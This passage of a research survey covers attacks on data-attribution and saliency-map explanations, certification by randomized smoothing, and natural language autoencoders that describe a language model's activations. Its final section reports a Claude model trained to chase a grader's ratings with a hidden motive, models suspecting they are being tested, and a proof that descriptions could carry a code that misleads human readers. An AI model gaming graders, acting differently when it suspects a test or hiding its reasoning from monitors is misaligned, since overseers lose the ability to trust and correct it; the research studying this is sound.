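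Yadav and colleagues tested the attack on logistic regression, a linear model that outputs probabilities. A pretrained ResNet-50 turned each image into 2,048 numbers, and the attack changed only the linear model trained on those numbers. For each of three image datasets, the researchers picked 50 training examples at random and tried to move each one to first place in the influence ranking.

| Dataset | Honest accuracy | Success with at most 3 points of accuracy lost | Best success, with accuracy lost |
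|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 64% | 90%, 5.7 points |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 92.2% | 88% | 94%, 5.4 points |
| Caltech-101 | 94.9% | 74% | 85%, 3.8 points |

Training with extra weight on the target never moved it to first place. The attack was less reliable when someone else calculated the scores with different test images, although the target often stayed near the top. Some examples can't reach the top. In a logistic regression without a constant term, an example whose features are all zero has zero influence whatever the weights, so it can never rank above examples whose influence is always positive. Yadav and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any rank the attacker aims for.

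They pay most for the examples with the highest scores. But they also use the formula above, whose sign gives the highest scores to the examples that raise the test loss most, so a buyer who followed the paper literally would pay most for the worst data. This looks like a slip, and it doesn't affect whether a trainer can manipulate the ranking.

The second attack targets fairness. Some developers use influence scores to reweight their training data and then train a fairer model. Yadav and colleagues undermined this method by multiplying all the weights of the first model by a constant. As with the cubed loan scores described earlier, no decision changes. But the influence scores do change, because in logistic regression an example's gradient is proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong class. If the model gives a correctly classified example a score of 2, that probability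 is 0.12. Multiplying the weights by 5 cuts it to 0.00005, while for a misclassified example with a score of −2 it rises from 0.88 to almost 1. Misclassified examples therefore dominate the influence scores. On Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, the attack increased the gap between groups' rates of favourable decisions in the final model by as much as 16%, with similar accuracy.

Yadav and colleagues suggest two defences but test neither. One is a cryptographic proof that the trainer trained the model honestly. The other is a check that the weights are at a minimum of the training loss, as the influence formula assumes. In the one-number example, the slope of the average training loss is zero at 16 but −2 at 14, so anyone with the training data could detect the change. This check is good for logistic regression but would be less conclusive for deep networks, because honest developers often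 stop training them before they reach a minimum. The auditor should also fix the penalty on large weights in advance, because a trainer who is free to choose a weaker penalty can get larger weights through honest training.

### Sellers who alter their own data

A seller who has no control over training can alter the data. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studies a developer who buys data repeatedly and retrains the model each time. For each test example, the developer pays the same amount for each of the 100 most influential training examples. The seller may make only small changes to real examples and must keep their labels.

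In the Shadow Attack, the seller knows what kind of data the developer uses and how the developer trains the model. The seller trains 50 imitation models on similar data and adjusts the images to raise their influence on those models. In the Outlier Attack, the seller only needs to query the developer's current model, and turns each image into an adversarial example that makes the model less confident in the correct label. This tends to raise the image's influence score, because the gradient ∇L(z) is large when the model does badly on an image.

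The developer will retrain the model before calculating payments, so the altered image has to be influential for a model the seller hasn't seen. Wang and colleagues prove that, for well-behaved losses, changing one of n examples and retraining shifts the influence scores by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so an image that scores highly on the old model will usually score highly on the new one.

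The table shows the Shadow Attack on a small network for handwritten digits, where the seller supplied about 3.5% of the data. TRAK is related to influence functions but is faster and designed for large networks.

| Scoring method | Seller's share of payments before | After | After as a share of before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Shapley | 1.5% | 4.4% | 286% |
| Influence functions | 5.0% | 10.0% | 202% |
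| TRAK | 3.9% | 9.4% | 239% |

Under Data Shapley, the seller went from earning less than half of an equal share to slightly more than an equal share. With influence functions, the seller started above an equal share and finished with nearly three times as much. The Outlier Attack's largest gain was on MNIST digits with logistic regression, where a seller with about 1% of the data raised its share from 1.0% to 6.3%. The attack also worked on a small language model trained on Shakespeare, raising the share from 0.35% to 0.92%.

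Random noise of the same size made no difference on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it raised the seller's share from 0.95% to 1.25%. The Outlier Attack raised it to 1.76%, so random noise alone achieved part of the attack's gain. Two possible defences, training on cropped and distorted copies of the images and paying only for correct predictions, did not reliably weaken the attacks.

The scores are still accurate as measures of influence, since the altered images probably do affect the retrained model more. But it is a mistake to treat influence as value, because a difficult image can change the weights a lot without making the model more useful to the developer.

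### Developers who want to pay less

Developers can use the same weakness against the people they pay. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp et al., 2026) studies payments to authors whose books trained a language model. It cites attribution companies and music rights societies, including STIM and SOCAN, that are promoting attribution-based payment schemes. In the paper's setting, an independent body calculates the payments honestly from authentic data and the model actually in use.

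The developer trains the model further to predict the authors' books better, which makes their gradients smaller, and copyright-free books worse, which makes their gradients larger. This shifts the scores towards the copyright-free books without the developer ever querying the scoring system. Smaller gradients may also explain why putting extra weight on a target failed in Yadav and colleagues' test, since a model has only a small gradient for an example it has learned well.

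Keating and colleagues used a model with 11 million parameters and 20 books, of which 15 earned money for their authors. The strongest attack cut the authors' total share by 62.5% under TRAK and by 16.7% under LoGra, another gradient-based method. After the attack, an AI judge matched the model's text to the right book 82% of the time, up from 67%. But the model's accuracy at predicting characters in unseen passages from the authors' books fell from 68% to 48%. Keating and colleagues say that developers can extract more value while paying less, but this is wrong on the second measure. Even without the unlearning step, accuracy fell to 61%, and payments fell by only 9.1% under TRAK. A commercial developer would probably not accept such losses, though they might be smaller in a large model.

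### One participant among ten

In federated learning, several participants, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends the changes to a server, which averages them. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) show that one participant can raise its score in this setting too. The main score is a version of Data Shapley that measures how much each participant's updates improve the shared model.

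The dishonest participant adds generated images, mostly of classes missing from its own data. In each round, it adjusts the generator's input so that training on the images would change the shared model in the same direction as recent updates and by a similar amount. It also makes the images such that the shared model's predictions for them match their labels.

Gao and colleagues made the lowest-scoring of ten participants the attacker. Across three datasets and three types of network, it rose from tenth place to between second and seventh. In one test, the new attack raised it to fourth, while the Shadow and Outlier attacks, adapted to this setting, raised it only to sixth and eighth. A standard defence that discards unusual updates caught the attacker less often than random guessing would have.

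The shared model's accuracy fell in six of the nine combinations, by up to 4.4 points, and rose by 7.1 points in another, although the paper describes it as stable. Where accuracy rose, the participant may have earned some of its extra credit by supplying missing classes, even if the images came from a generator rather than its patients. A simpler version of the attack is clearer evidence of manipulation, because the participant copied the direction in which the model was already moving, which adds little new information, and still rose from tenth to seventh in the ranking.

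### A certificate for the ranking

Certificates for saliency maps limit how much a map can change when someone alters the image. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, try to limit how much an influence score can change when the training data shift. They measure the shift by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the examples to turn one dataset into the other. For every shift up to ε, the score should stay within

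score ± ε · S

where S is the greatest rate at which the score can change. If the intervals of two training examples don't overlap, their order is certified.

For deep networks, Li and colleagues certify TRAK scores, which have the form φ(z_test)ᵀ Q⁻¹ φ(z). φ(z) is a list of gradients for the example z, and Q measures how much these lists vary across the training data in each direction. Q⁻¹ magnifies directions with little variation. If the variance is 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in another, Q⁻¹ multiplies movement in the second direction by 10,000, so a tiny movement there can change the scores a lot.

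Straight-line distance treats both directions alike, so S has to be large enough for the worst one. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the largest variance was about 270,000 times the smallest. S was 77 million, every interval overlapped the others, and the method certified none of the pairs. The paper's "natural" distance divides each movement by the typical spread in its direction. In the example, a movement of 0.01 counts as 0.01 in the first direction and as 1 in the second. Using the natural distance lowered S to about 1 million, and the method certified 68.7% of the pairs.

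The scores are identical in both cases, but different shifts count as small, so the two percentages measure protection against different threats. The certified shifts are also tiny. By the paper's formulas, two intervals can be separate only if ε is below 1/(2R), where R is the greatest length of any training example's list of gradients, measured in the natural distance. The reported S implies that R is at least 70, so ε must be below about 0.007. An average shift of 0.007 across 50,000 training images is enough to move about five of them by a distance of 70.

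The proof also has gaps. It ignores terms that grow with the square of ε. For unusual test images, the algorithm caps one of the factors in S, which makes the intervals narrower than the theorem allows. The calculation also keeps the network's trained weights fixed, and in the experiment only the last layer had been trained on CIFAR-10.

The certificate doesn't fully cover any of these attacks. Yadav and colleagues' trainer and Keating and colleagues' developer change the weights and leave the scored data alone, so there is no data shift for the certificate to bound. Gao and colleagues' participant changes its updates over many rounds of training, and the server uses a different kind of score. Wang and colleagues' sellers come closest, because they make small changes to the data. For models such as logistic regression, Li and colleagues have a version of the certificate that allows for retraining.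 But both versions hold the scored example fixed while the rest of the data shift, and a seller profits by changing the scored example. The certificate could limit the effect on other sellers' scores, which Wang and colleagues prove is small anyway.

Self-influence, a by-product of the certificate, may be more useful against dishonest sellers. An example's self-influence, φ(z)ᵀ Q⁻¹ φ(z), is high when its gradients are unusual. Li and colleagues corrupted 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels and found 94.1% of the wrong labels among the 20% of images with the highest self-influence. The Outlier Attack works by producing large gradients, so the same check might flag its images, though nobody has tested this. A developer who refused to pay for any flagged image would also penalise sellers of rare but correct examples, which are often the most useful for training.

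## Saliency maps with certified stability

Stability certificates are most developed for saliency maps, which have one number per pixel. This makes it easier to state exactly what must stay the same when someone alters the input than it is for explanations that are pictures or text. Certificates now exist for individual pixels, but only for alterations much smaller than those in the published attacks.

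### Changing the map and keeping the label

The simplest saliency map is a gradient, which measures how fast the predicted class's score changes as each pixel changes. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered photographs so that the map changed but the predicted label did not. Their attack changes the image step by step in the direction that changes the map most. It changes no pixel value by more than 8 of 255 levels and keeps only images that the model still gives the original label. One version moves the map's focus to a region the attacker chooses, such as a cloud above the trailer truck in one photograph.

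They tested 512 ImageNet photographs with three kinds of saliency map. The attacks changed the maps far more than random noise did, but noise also had a large effect. When they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 levels, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000, although the overall shape of the map mostly survived. They also attacked influence functions by altering the test image, which none of the attacks on training-data rankings described earlier did. On average, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five.

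The gradient at the altered image is correct for that image, and the instability comes from the network. A saliency map can therefore be faithful at both the original and the altered image and still be unstable. Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that the maps are wrong.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and imposed a complete map of their choice. They looked for an altered image x′ that minimises

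‖h(x′) − h_target‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where h is the saliency map, g the network's output and γ a weight. The first term pulls the map towards the target and the second keeps the output where it was. With this method, they gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat. It worked for six kinds of map, with 100 images each, and no label changed.

Dombrowski and colleagues trace the weakness to curvature. All images with the same score form a surface, like a contour line on a hill, and the gradient is at right angles to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a lot without changing the score. A step of 0.1 along a circular contour turns the gradient by 57° if the radius is 0.1, but by only 0.6° if the radius is 10. They prove that the gradient's direction changes by at most the largest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface.

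Much of the curvature comes from ReLU, a function inside most image networks that is zero for negative inputs and rises in a straight line for positive ones, so its graph has a kink at zero. Their defence draws the map from a copy of the network in which a rounded curve replaces the kink. This largely restored the original maps, and attacks aimed directly at the rounded copy also did less damage. But the theorem's bound depends on an unspecified constant that varies with the network's weights, so the theorem explains the weakness but does not certify any particular map.

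Both attacks need the network's gradients. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) presents an attack that needs only predictions and saliency maps. The attacker finds the classifier's second choice for the image, say "cat" for a photograph of a dog, and takes a photograph that the classifier is very sure shows a cat. The attacker then faintly blends the cat photograph's most important pixel values into the dog photograph in a single step.

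With a blend of 6% and the top tenth of the cat's positive features, the attack changed a transformer's gradient map by 75%, measured as the total change divided by the total of the original map. Gaussian noise of comparable strength changed it by 41%. On ResNet-18, the figures were 61% and 52%, so noise alone could produce most of the effect there. For another kind of map, DeepLIFT SHAP, noise caused slightly more change than the attack on ResNet-18 when the attack used only 1% or 5% of the features. The classifier's confidence changed by about 2 percentage points in the two gradient-map tests. An attacker needs little access to disturb a map this way, but can't choose what the new map shows.

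### Randomised smoothing

The certificates build on a technique for protecting labels from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). The technique makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common class.

Suppose there are two classes, and the winner gets a share p of the votes. If someone alters the image slightly, the noisy copies of the new image largely overlap with those of the old one, so the vote cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues work out the worst possible classifier, which has a flat boundary at right angles to the alteration. Even for that classifier, an alteration δ leaves the winner with a share of at least

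Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where ‖δ‖ is the straight-line length of the alteration and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. The winner keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.32. An alteration of length 0.2 could cut the winner's share from 90% to about 68%, and one of length 0.32 could cut it to 50%.

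If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an alteration of length 1 can change one value from black to white, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each. The proof requires no assumptions about the network, so it works for very large ones. Nobody can calculate p exactly, so the software estimates a lower limit from a sample, and the certificate holds with high probability rather than certainty.

Cohen and colleagues also show that accuracy falls as the certified radius grows. On ImageNet, their smoothed classifier for radius 0.5 classified 67% of photographs correctly, and provably stayed correct within that radius on 49% of all photographs. For radius 3, the figures were 44% and 12%.

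### A yes or no for each pixel

Earlier certificates for saliency maps gave one number per image, such as a guaranteed overlap between the most important pixels before and after an attack. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately. They first set each pixel in the map to 1 if it is among the top K% by importance and to 0 otherwise. They then compute this binary map for many noisy copies of the image. A pixel counts as certified if it has the same value in more than a share τ of the copies, and the rest appear grey.

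The radius has the same form as before, but with the threshold τ in place of the pixel's own share:

R = σΦ⁻¹(τ)

Suppose σ is 0.25 and a pixel is in the top group in 90% of the noisy copies. Certified on its own, it would have a radius of 0.32. If τ is 0.75, however, it gets the same radius as every other certified pixel, 0.17. Raising τ to 0.9 would give the whole map a radius of 0.32, but every pixel with a share below 90% would turn grey.

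The proof guarantees that no alteration shorter than R flips the majority answer for a certified pixel from important to unimportant. The theorem as stated is slightly too strong, because it says the pixel gets the same result after any such alteration. By Cohen and colleagues' formula, the alteration could lower the pixel's share from 75% to just over 50%, which is below the threshold, so the procedure might mark the pixel grey on the altered image.

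Certifying many pixels also raises the chance of false certificates, a problem that *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) had identified for a related task. An image of 224 by 224 pixels needs 50,176 tests. If each had a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, up to about 50 pixels could be certified wrongly. Stricter tests reduce this risk but leave more pixels grey. Anani and colleagues used 100 noisy copies per image, which was too few to certify any pixel at τ = 0.95. A pixel whose true share is exactly 95% has a 0.6% chance of getting the same answer on all 100 copies, and the 99.9% confidence they wanted allows at most 0.1%.

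They tested 12 kinds of saliency map on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 photographs that two of the classifiers had labelled with high confidence. Most results use σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, which give a radius of 0.10. The attack by Ghorbani and colleagues that started this line of work can change each value by up to 8 levels, which allows an alteration of length 12, about 120 times the radius. The certificate therefore doesn't rule out that attack.

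Results differed greatly between kinds of map. Almost every pixel turned grey in several gradient-based maps that used the input pixels directly. Among the maps that used input pixels, RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the score changes, had the highest share of certified pixels, followed by LRP, which passes the score backwards through the network layer by layer. Maps from the network's last layer were more stable, but they are coarse because the software enlarges a small grid to the size of the image.

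On ResNet-18, two kinds of last-layer map were the most stable but also useless. They showed nearly the same grid pattern for every image, so noise hardly changed them. To test whether maps highlight the right place, Anani and colleagues arranged four photographs of different classes in a square and counted how many of the certified important pixels fell in the photograph of the class being explained. The two last-layer maps did no better than chance. RISE and LRP were almost perfect with K at 10%. Deleting the pixels certified as important in their maps also lowered the classifier's confidence fastest, which is some evidence that RISE and LRP are faithful.

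A certified map loses detail because it doesn't show how much more one important pixel matters than another, although overlaying maps for K = 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% restores a rough ranking. The certificate applies to the majority vote over noisy copies of the image, not to the map of the original image. It also doesn't cover the classifier's label. A small alteration could change the label while the certified pixels keep their majority answers, so a careful user would certify the label as well.

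### Certifying that the marked pixels are enough

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, instead certify how stable a classifier's decision is. They keep the pixels that a map marks as important, mask the rest, and check whether the decision stays the same when a few masked pieces are restored. In one example, the pieces that LIME marked were enough for a classifier to recognise a loggerhead turtle, but adding three more changed the answer to "coral reef".

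Their method adds random sets of up to r pieces to the marked ones and counts how often the decision stays the same. About 150 trials are enough to estimate this share to within 10 percentage points with 90% confidence, for any model. The method works on the original classifier, without added noise. It is also closer to a test of faithfulness, because it checks whether the marked pieces support the decision. But the result applies to only one image, so if an attacker alters the image, the new map needs a new test. Even when the share is high, a few additions may still change the decision.

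### Training networks to have stable maps

Another approach is to train the network so that its gradients change slowly. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) compares several ways to do this. The table shows its results on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Sensitivity is the largest change an attack could cause in the direction of the gradient map, from 0 for no change to 2 for a complete reversal.

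| Training | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-50: sensitivity | Transformer: accuracy | Transformer: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Penalty on large gradients | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Rounded ReLU from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Rounded ReLU swapped in afterwards | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

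The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step, and raising it requires no extra computation. The gradient penalty worked about as well but made training roughly four times slower. For ResNet-50, a fall from 0.61 to 0.10 means the attack could turn the gradient by about 6° instead of 36°. The results varied a lot between images, and the transformer had little instability to remove.

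Large steps help because they prevent training from settling in a narrow valley. In a valley with curvature c, a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηc, so the distance shrinks only if ηc is below 2. Raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.4 therefore lowers the curvature limit from 20 to 5. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, limiting how sharply the error curves as the weights change also tends to limit how sharply it curves as the pixels change, which is what matters for the map.

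In the last row of the table, rounding the ReLUs after training made the ResNet's map almost perfectly stable but left the network guessing. The earlier defence by Dombrowski and colleagues uses a rounded copy only to draw the map and leaves decisions to the original network, so accuracy doesn't suffer. But if the copy can no longer classify, its map may be a poor guide to the original. How serious this is depends on how much rounding the developer uses.

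These gains often do not carry over to maps made from a transformer's attention weights, which record how strongly the network links one part of the image to another. The weights add up to 1, and a large learning rate tends to concentrate them on a few parts, so an attack can shift more of the total. A different form of attention avoided the problem, but it can't reuse the trained weights of existing transformers. The experiments used models trained from scratch on small datasets, so it is unclear how much a large pretrained model would gain.

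*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trains the classifier for another kind of consistency, in which the saliency map moves with the image under geometric transformations. None of these methods produces a certificate. The evidence for them is that particular attacks did less damage, and Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had only this kind of evidence.

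### A certificate does not bind the model owner

Every certificate here applies only to small changes in the input of a fixed network, so the owner can still choose a network whose map is stable but misleading. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) explains mathematically why this is possible: real data fill only a thin part of the space of possible inputs, and a function can have any slope in directions that leave the data while keeping the same values on the data.

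Suppose two pixels, a and b, have the same brightness in every real image. Two models that compute the scores 2a and 2b then give the same scores and decisions on all real images. But the first has the gradient (2, 0) and the second (0, 2), so an owner whose model uses b can switch to the one that uses a and show the auditor a different saliency map. Each gradient is the same at every input, so both maps would pass any stability test at any radius.

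The other guarantees described so far are just as specific. Li and colleagues' certificate for training-data rankings covers shifts in the data, and the guarantees for loan advice cover later changes to the model. No certificate of stability establishes that an explanation is faithful, as the constant grid patterns show. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, lists stability and faithfulness as separate criteria.

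### What a certificate for a generated explanation would need

Smoothing can also cover outputs more complicated than a label. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) runs a model on many noisy copies of the input, looks for the smallest ball that contains half of the outputs, and returns the ball's centre. If the input changes slightly, the new ball and a somewhat larger version of the old one must share at least one output, because their shares of the outputs add up to more than 100%. The distance between the two centres is therefore at most the sum of the two radii.

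This requires a distance between outputs. For images, Kumar and Goldstein used a perceptual distance, which compares how a neural network responds to two images and roughly matches human judgements of similarity. They tested it on BigGAN, a generator that produces an image from 128 numbers. The certificates covered changes of length 0.01 to 0.05 in those numbers. The bounds were loose. Each bound was ten times the measured radius because of shortcuts in the calculation and the properties of the perceptual distance.

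To certify a counterfactual image this way, researchers would have to decide whether the certificate covers changes to the photograph, to the generator's random starting noise or to both. They would also need a distance that is large whenever two pictures suggest different reasons for the decision. A perceptual distance might be large when the background changes but small when a small tumour is added. Researchers would need a separate guarantee that the counterfactual is valid, meaning that it changes the model's decision as intended, because, as with adversarial examples, a tiny difference between two pictures can change the decision.

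The same questions are harder to answer for text. Nobody can add Gaussian noise to a word, so the certificate would have to list the permitted changes, such as replacing a word with a synonym. The distance between two explanations would have to reflect their meaning instead of their wording. "The loan was refused because of income" and "the loan was not refused because of income" differ by one word, while two sentences with no words in common can give the same reason. If another language model measured the distance, an attacker could try to fool that model too, and the certificate would be only as reliable as the model's measurements.

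## Written descriptions of a language model's activations

Researchers now train language models to describe in English what is going on inside another language model. Such written explanations are easy to read but hard to certify. Feature visualisation produces pictures, from which the viewer has to work out what a neuron detects. A written description gives an answer directly, but that answer can be wrong even when it is fluent.

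A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token. Researchers who study language models often call this whole list an activation, although in image networks the word meant one neuron's response. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the list has 3,584 numbers. The activation for one token can contain information about the earlier text, such as its topic and language, and about what the model is likely to write next.

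### From numbers to words and back

An autoencoder is a pair of networks, one that compresses data and one that restores it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built autoencoders whose compressed form is English text. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Both networks start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation, h, and writes a description, z, of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and computes an activation from it, AR(z). Training makes this loss small:

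L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

This is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one, averaged over many activations and descriptions. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1. They report the result as the share of variance explained,

1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose the activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned h̄ would have a loss of 0.5 and explain nothing, while one with a loss of 0.15 would explain 70% of the variance. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 60–80%.

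The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, which makes it more likely to write the kind of description that led to good reconstructions.

A fresh copy of a language model has never received an activation as input and responds to one with nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a warm start. They show Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and ask it to imagine which features a language model would use to predict the next words. They then train the verbaliser to write these guesses when it receives the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. The verbaliser therefore first learns to imitate guesses by a model that was given the text but no activations. The warm start alone explains 30–40% of the variance.

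### Why the text need not be true

The loss compares two lists of numbers and does not depend on what the words mean. If the verbaliser always writes "dog" for activations about cats and "cat" for activations about dogs, the reconstructor can learn this code, and the loss will be the same as if both networks used the words normally.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, generalises this into a proof. Let σ be any rule that replaces each possible text with a different one, without ever giving two texts the same replacement. If the verbaliser applies σ to its description and the reconstructor undoes it before reading, the rebuilt activation is

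AR(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = AR(z)

Each activation's reconstruction stays the same, but a person reads different claims in σ(z) than in z. A reconstruction score, however high, therefore cannot guarantee that the descriptions are true.

The proof doesn't show that training produces such codes, and the warm start makes ordinary English much more likely. In some early runs without it, the text became garbled even as the share of variance explained went up. With the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a hidden code. When they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on meaning. But the reconstructor can also use the meaning of a false sentence if the verbaliser writes that sentence consistently.

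### Evidence that the descriptions carry information

Some of the best evidence comes from a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case where it replied in Russian, the descriptions had mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the same pattern in five conversations with five different languages. From the descriptions, they suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they confirmed this without the autoencoder by looking for such examples and finding them.

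They also tested whether editing a description changes what the model does. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", and ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They added a multiple of the difference between the two results to the model's real activation. The edit worked about half the time, and the most common new rhymes were "mouse" and "house". Some of the other lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

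This shows that the reconstructor has learned how words correspond to directions inside the model. It is weaker evidence that the original description was right, because adding a "mouse" direction might produce mice in any poem. A second experiment avoids part of this problem. Opus 4.6's instructions rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers had trouble reproducing it through Anthropic's public interface.

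In a larger test, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it predicted an automatic grader would rate highly, such as adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent acting as auditor then had to find the motive behind these habits without access to the training data that had created it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with an autoencoder. Without one, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when it had other tools for studying the model's internals.

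The success rate is low, but the improvement is large. Its implications for accuracy are less clear, because the verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model and had the same information in its weights. A description that names the motive might come from the activation or from those weights. Either would be useful to an auditor, but only the first would be an accurate reading of the activation. The choice of layer also mattered. Autoencoders trained on a later layer produced descriptions of individual habits but not of the motive behind them.

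Anthropic also uses the descriptions to estimate how often a model suspects that it is taking a test. The descriptions indicated this suspicion on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven. Nobody can observe what the model believes, so these results support comparisons between tests but don't establish how often the model is suspicious. The percentages also depend on an arbitrary rule, which counts a conversation if any of 50 sampled descriptions mentions testing.

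### The right dynasty and the wrong king

Descriptions often contain invented details. In the poem experiment, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. If a text is about a historical dynasty, the description may name a king of that dynasty whom the text never mentions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims about the text from the descriptions and check them. For Opus 4.6, 64% of the claims about themes were true of the text, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about specific details. Most of the false claims were at least related to the text's subject. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with further training.

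They found that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. They advise users to look for overall themes, give more weight to claims that recur and confirm anything important by other methods.

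All these figures concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. But people use the descriptions to learn what the model is planning or suspects, and no one can check claims about that by reading a text. Those claims might be more or less accurate than the ones about names and quotations.

### Starting from false descriptions

Because of the warm start, a description may come partly from Claude's guesses rather than from the activation. In 2026, researchers tested how much comes from each on Qwen2.5-7B by changing only the guesses used in training.

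The researchers first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess. After the warm start, the verbaliser reliably repeated it. Within 100 steps of the main training, which ran for about 780, the sentence had disappeared from every description. The researchers point out that descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space that could be used to help the reconstructor.

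They then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the guesses themselves, for example by comparing a list of shops to Carthage's merchant networks. These references were harder to separate from the useful content, but only 9% of descriptions mentioned Carthage after 100 steps, and 0.6% did after 200. At the end, 2 of 1,000 descriptions still mentioned Carthage, one of them in a reference to Carthage College, and neither expressed affection for it.

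For the third test, Claude had to make every statement false. Claude Opus 4.8 split the finished descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and scored each claim from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The table gives the average scores as percentages.

| Guesses used for the warm start | Variance explained: after warm start, at the end | Claims true of the text: after warm start, at the end |
|---|---|---|
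| Ordinary | 61%, 70% | 21%, 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 33%, 68% | 0.08%, 0.7% |

The version with the false start ended up explaining almost as much variance as the ordinary one, although 99.3% of its claims were untrue of the text. The main training made this version only slightly more truthful, and it made the ordinary version considerably less truthful while improving its reconstructions. Denamganaï cites this experiment as a real case in which descriptions had a high reconstruction score but couldn't be taken at face value.

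The researchers offer two hypotheses. The first is that a few true fragments are enough for the reconstructor. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and earlier work had found that the paragraph about the last token affects the reconstruction far more than the rest. When the researchers trained an autoencoder on only that paragraph of the guesses, it explained 67% of the variance. The second hypothesis is that the false claims depend on the text in a regular way. If Claude tends to invent one kind of falsehood for recipes and another for court records, the reconstructor can learn to infer the kind of text from the falsehood. Both hypotheses could be true. The second describes something similar to the cat-and-dog code, but which nobody designed.

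The scores may be somewhat too low. In a published example, the text was about exercise and broke off at "exer". The version with the false start got the subject and the fragment right but surrounded them with invented phrases. The experiment also used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's own training run for it. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 produces far more truthful descriptions, so the 7.6% shouldn't be applied to Claude. But that autoencoder explains only 61% of the variance, less than either of the small autoencoders. This is another sign that the reconstruction score doesn't reliably show whether a description is true.

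### Telling a true account from a near miss

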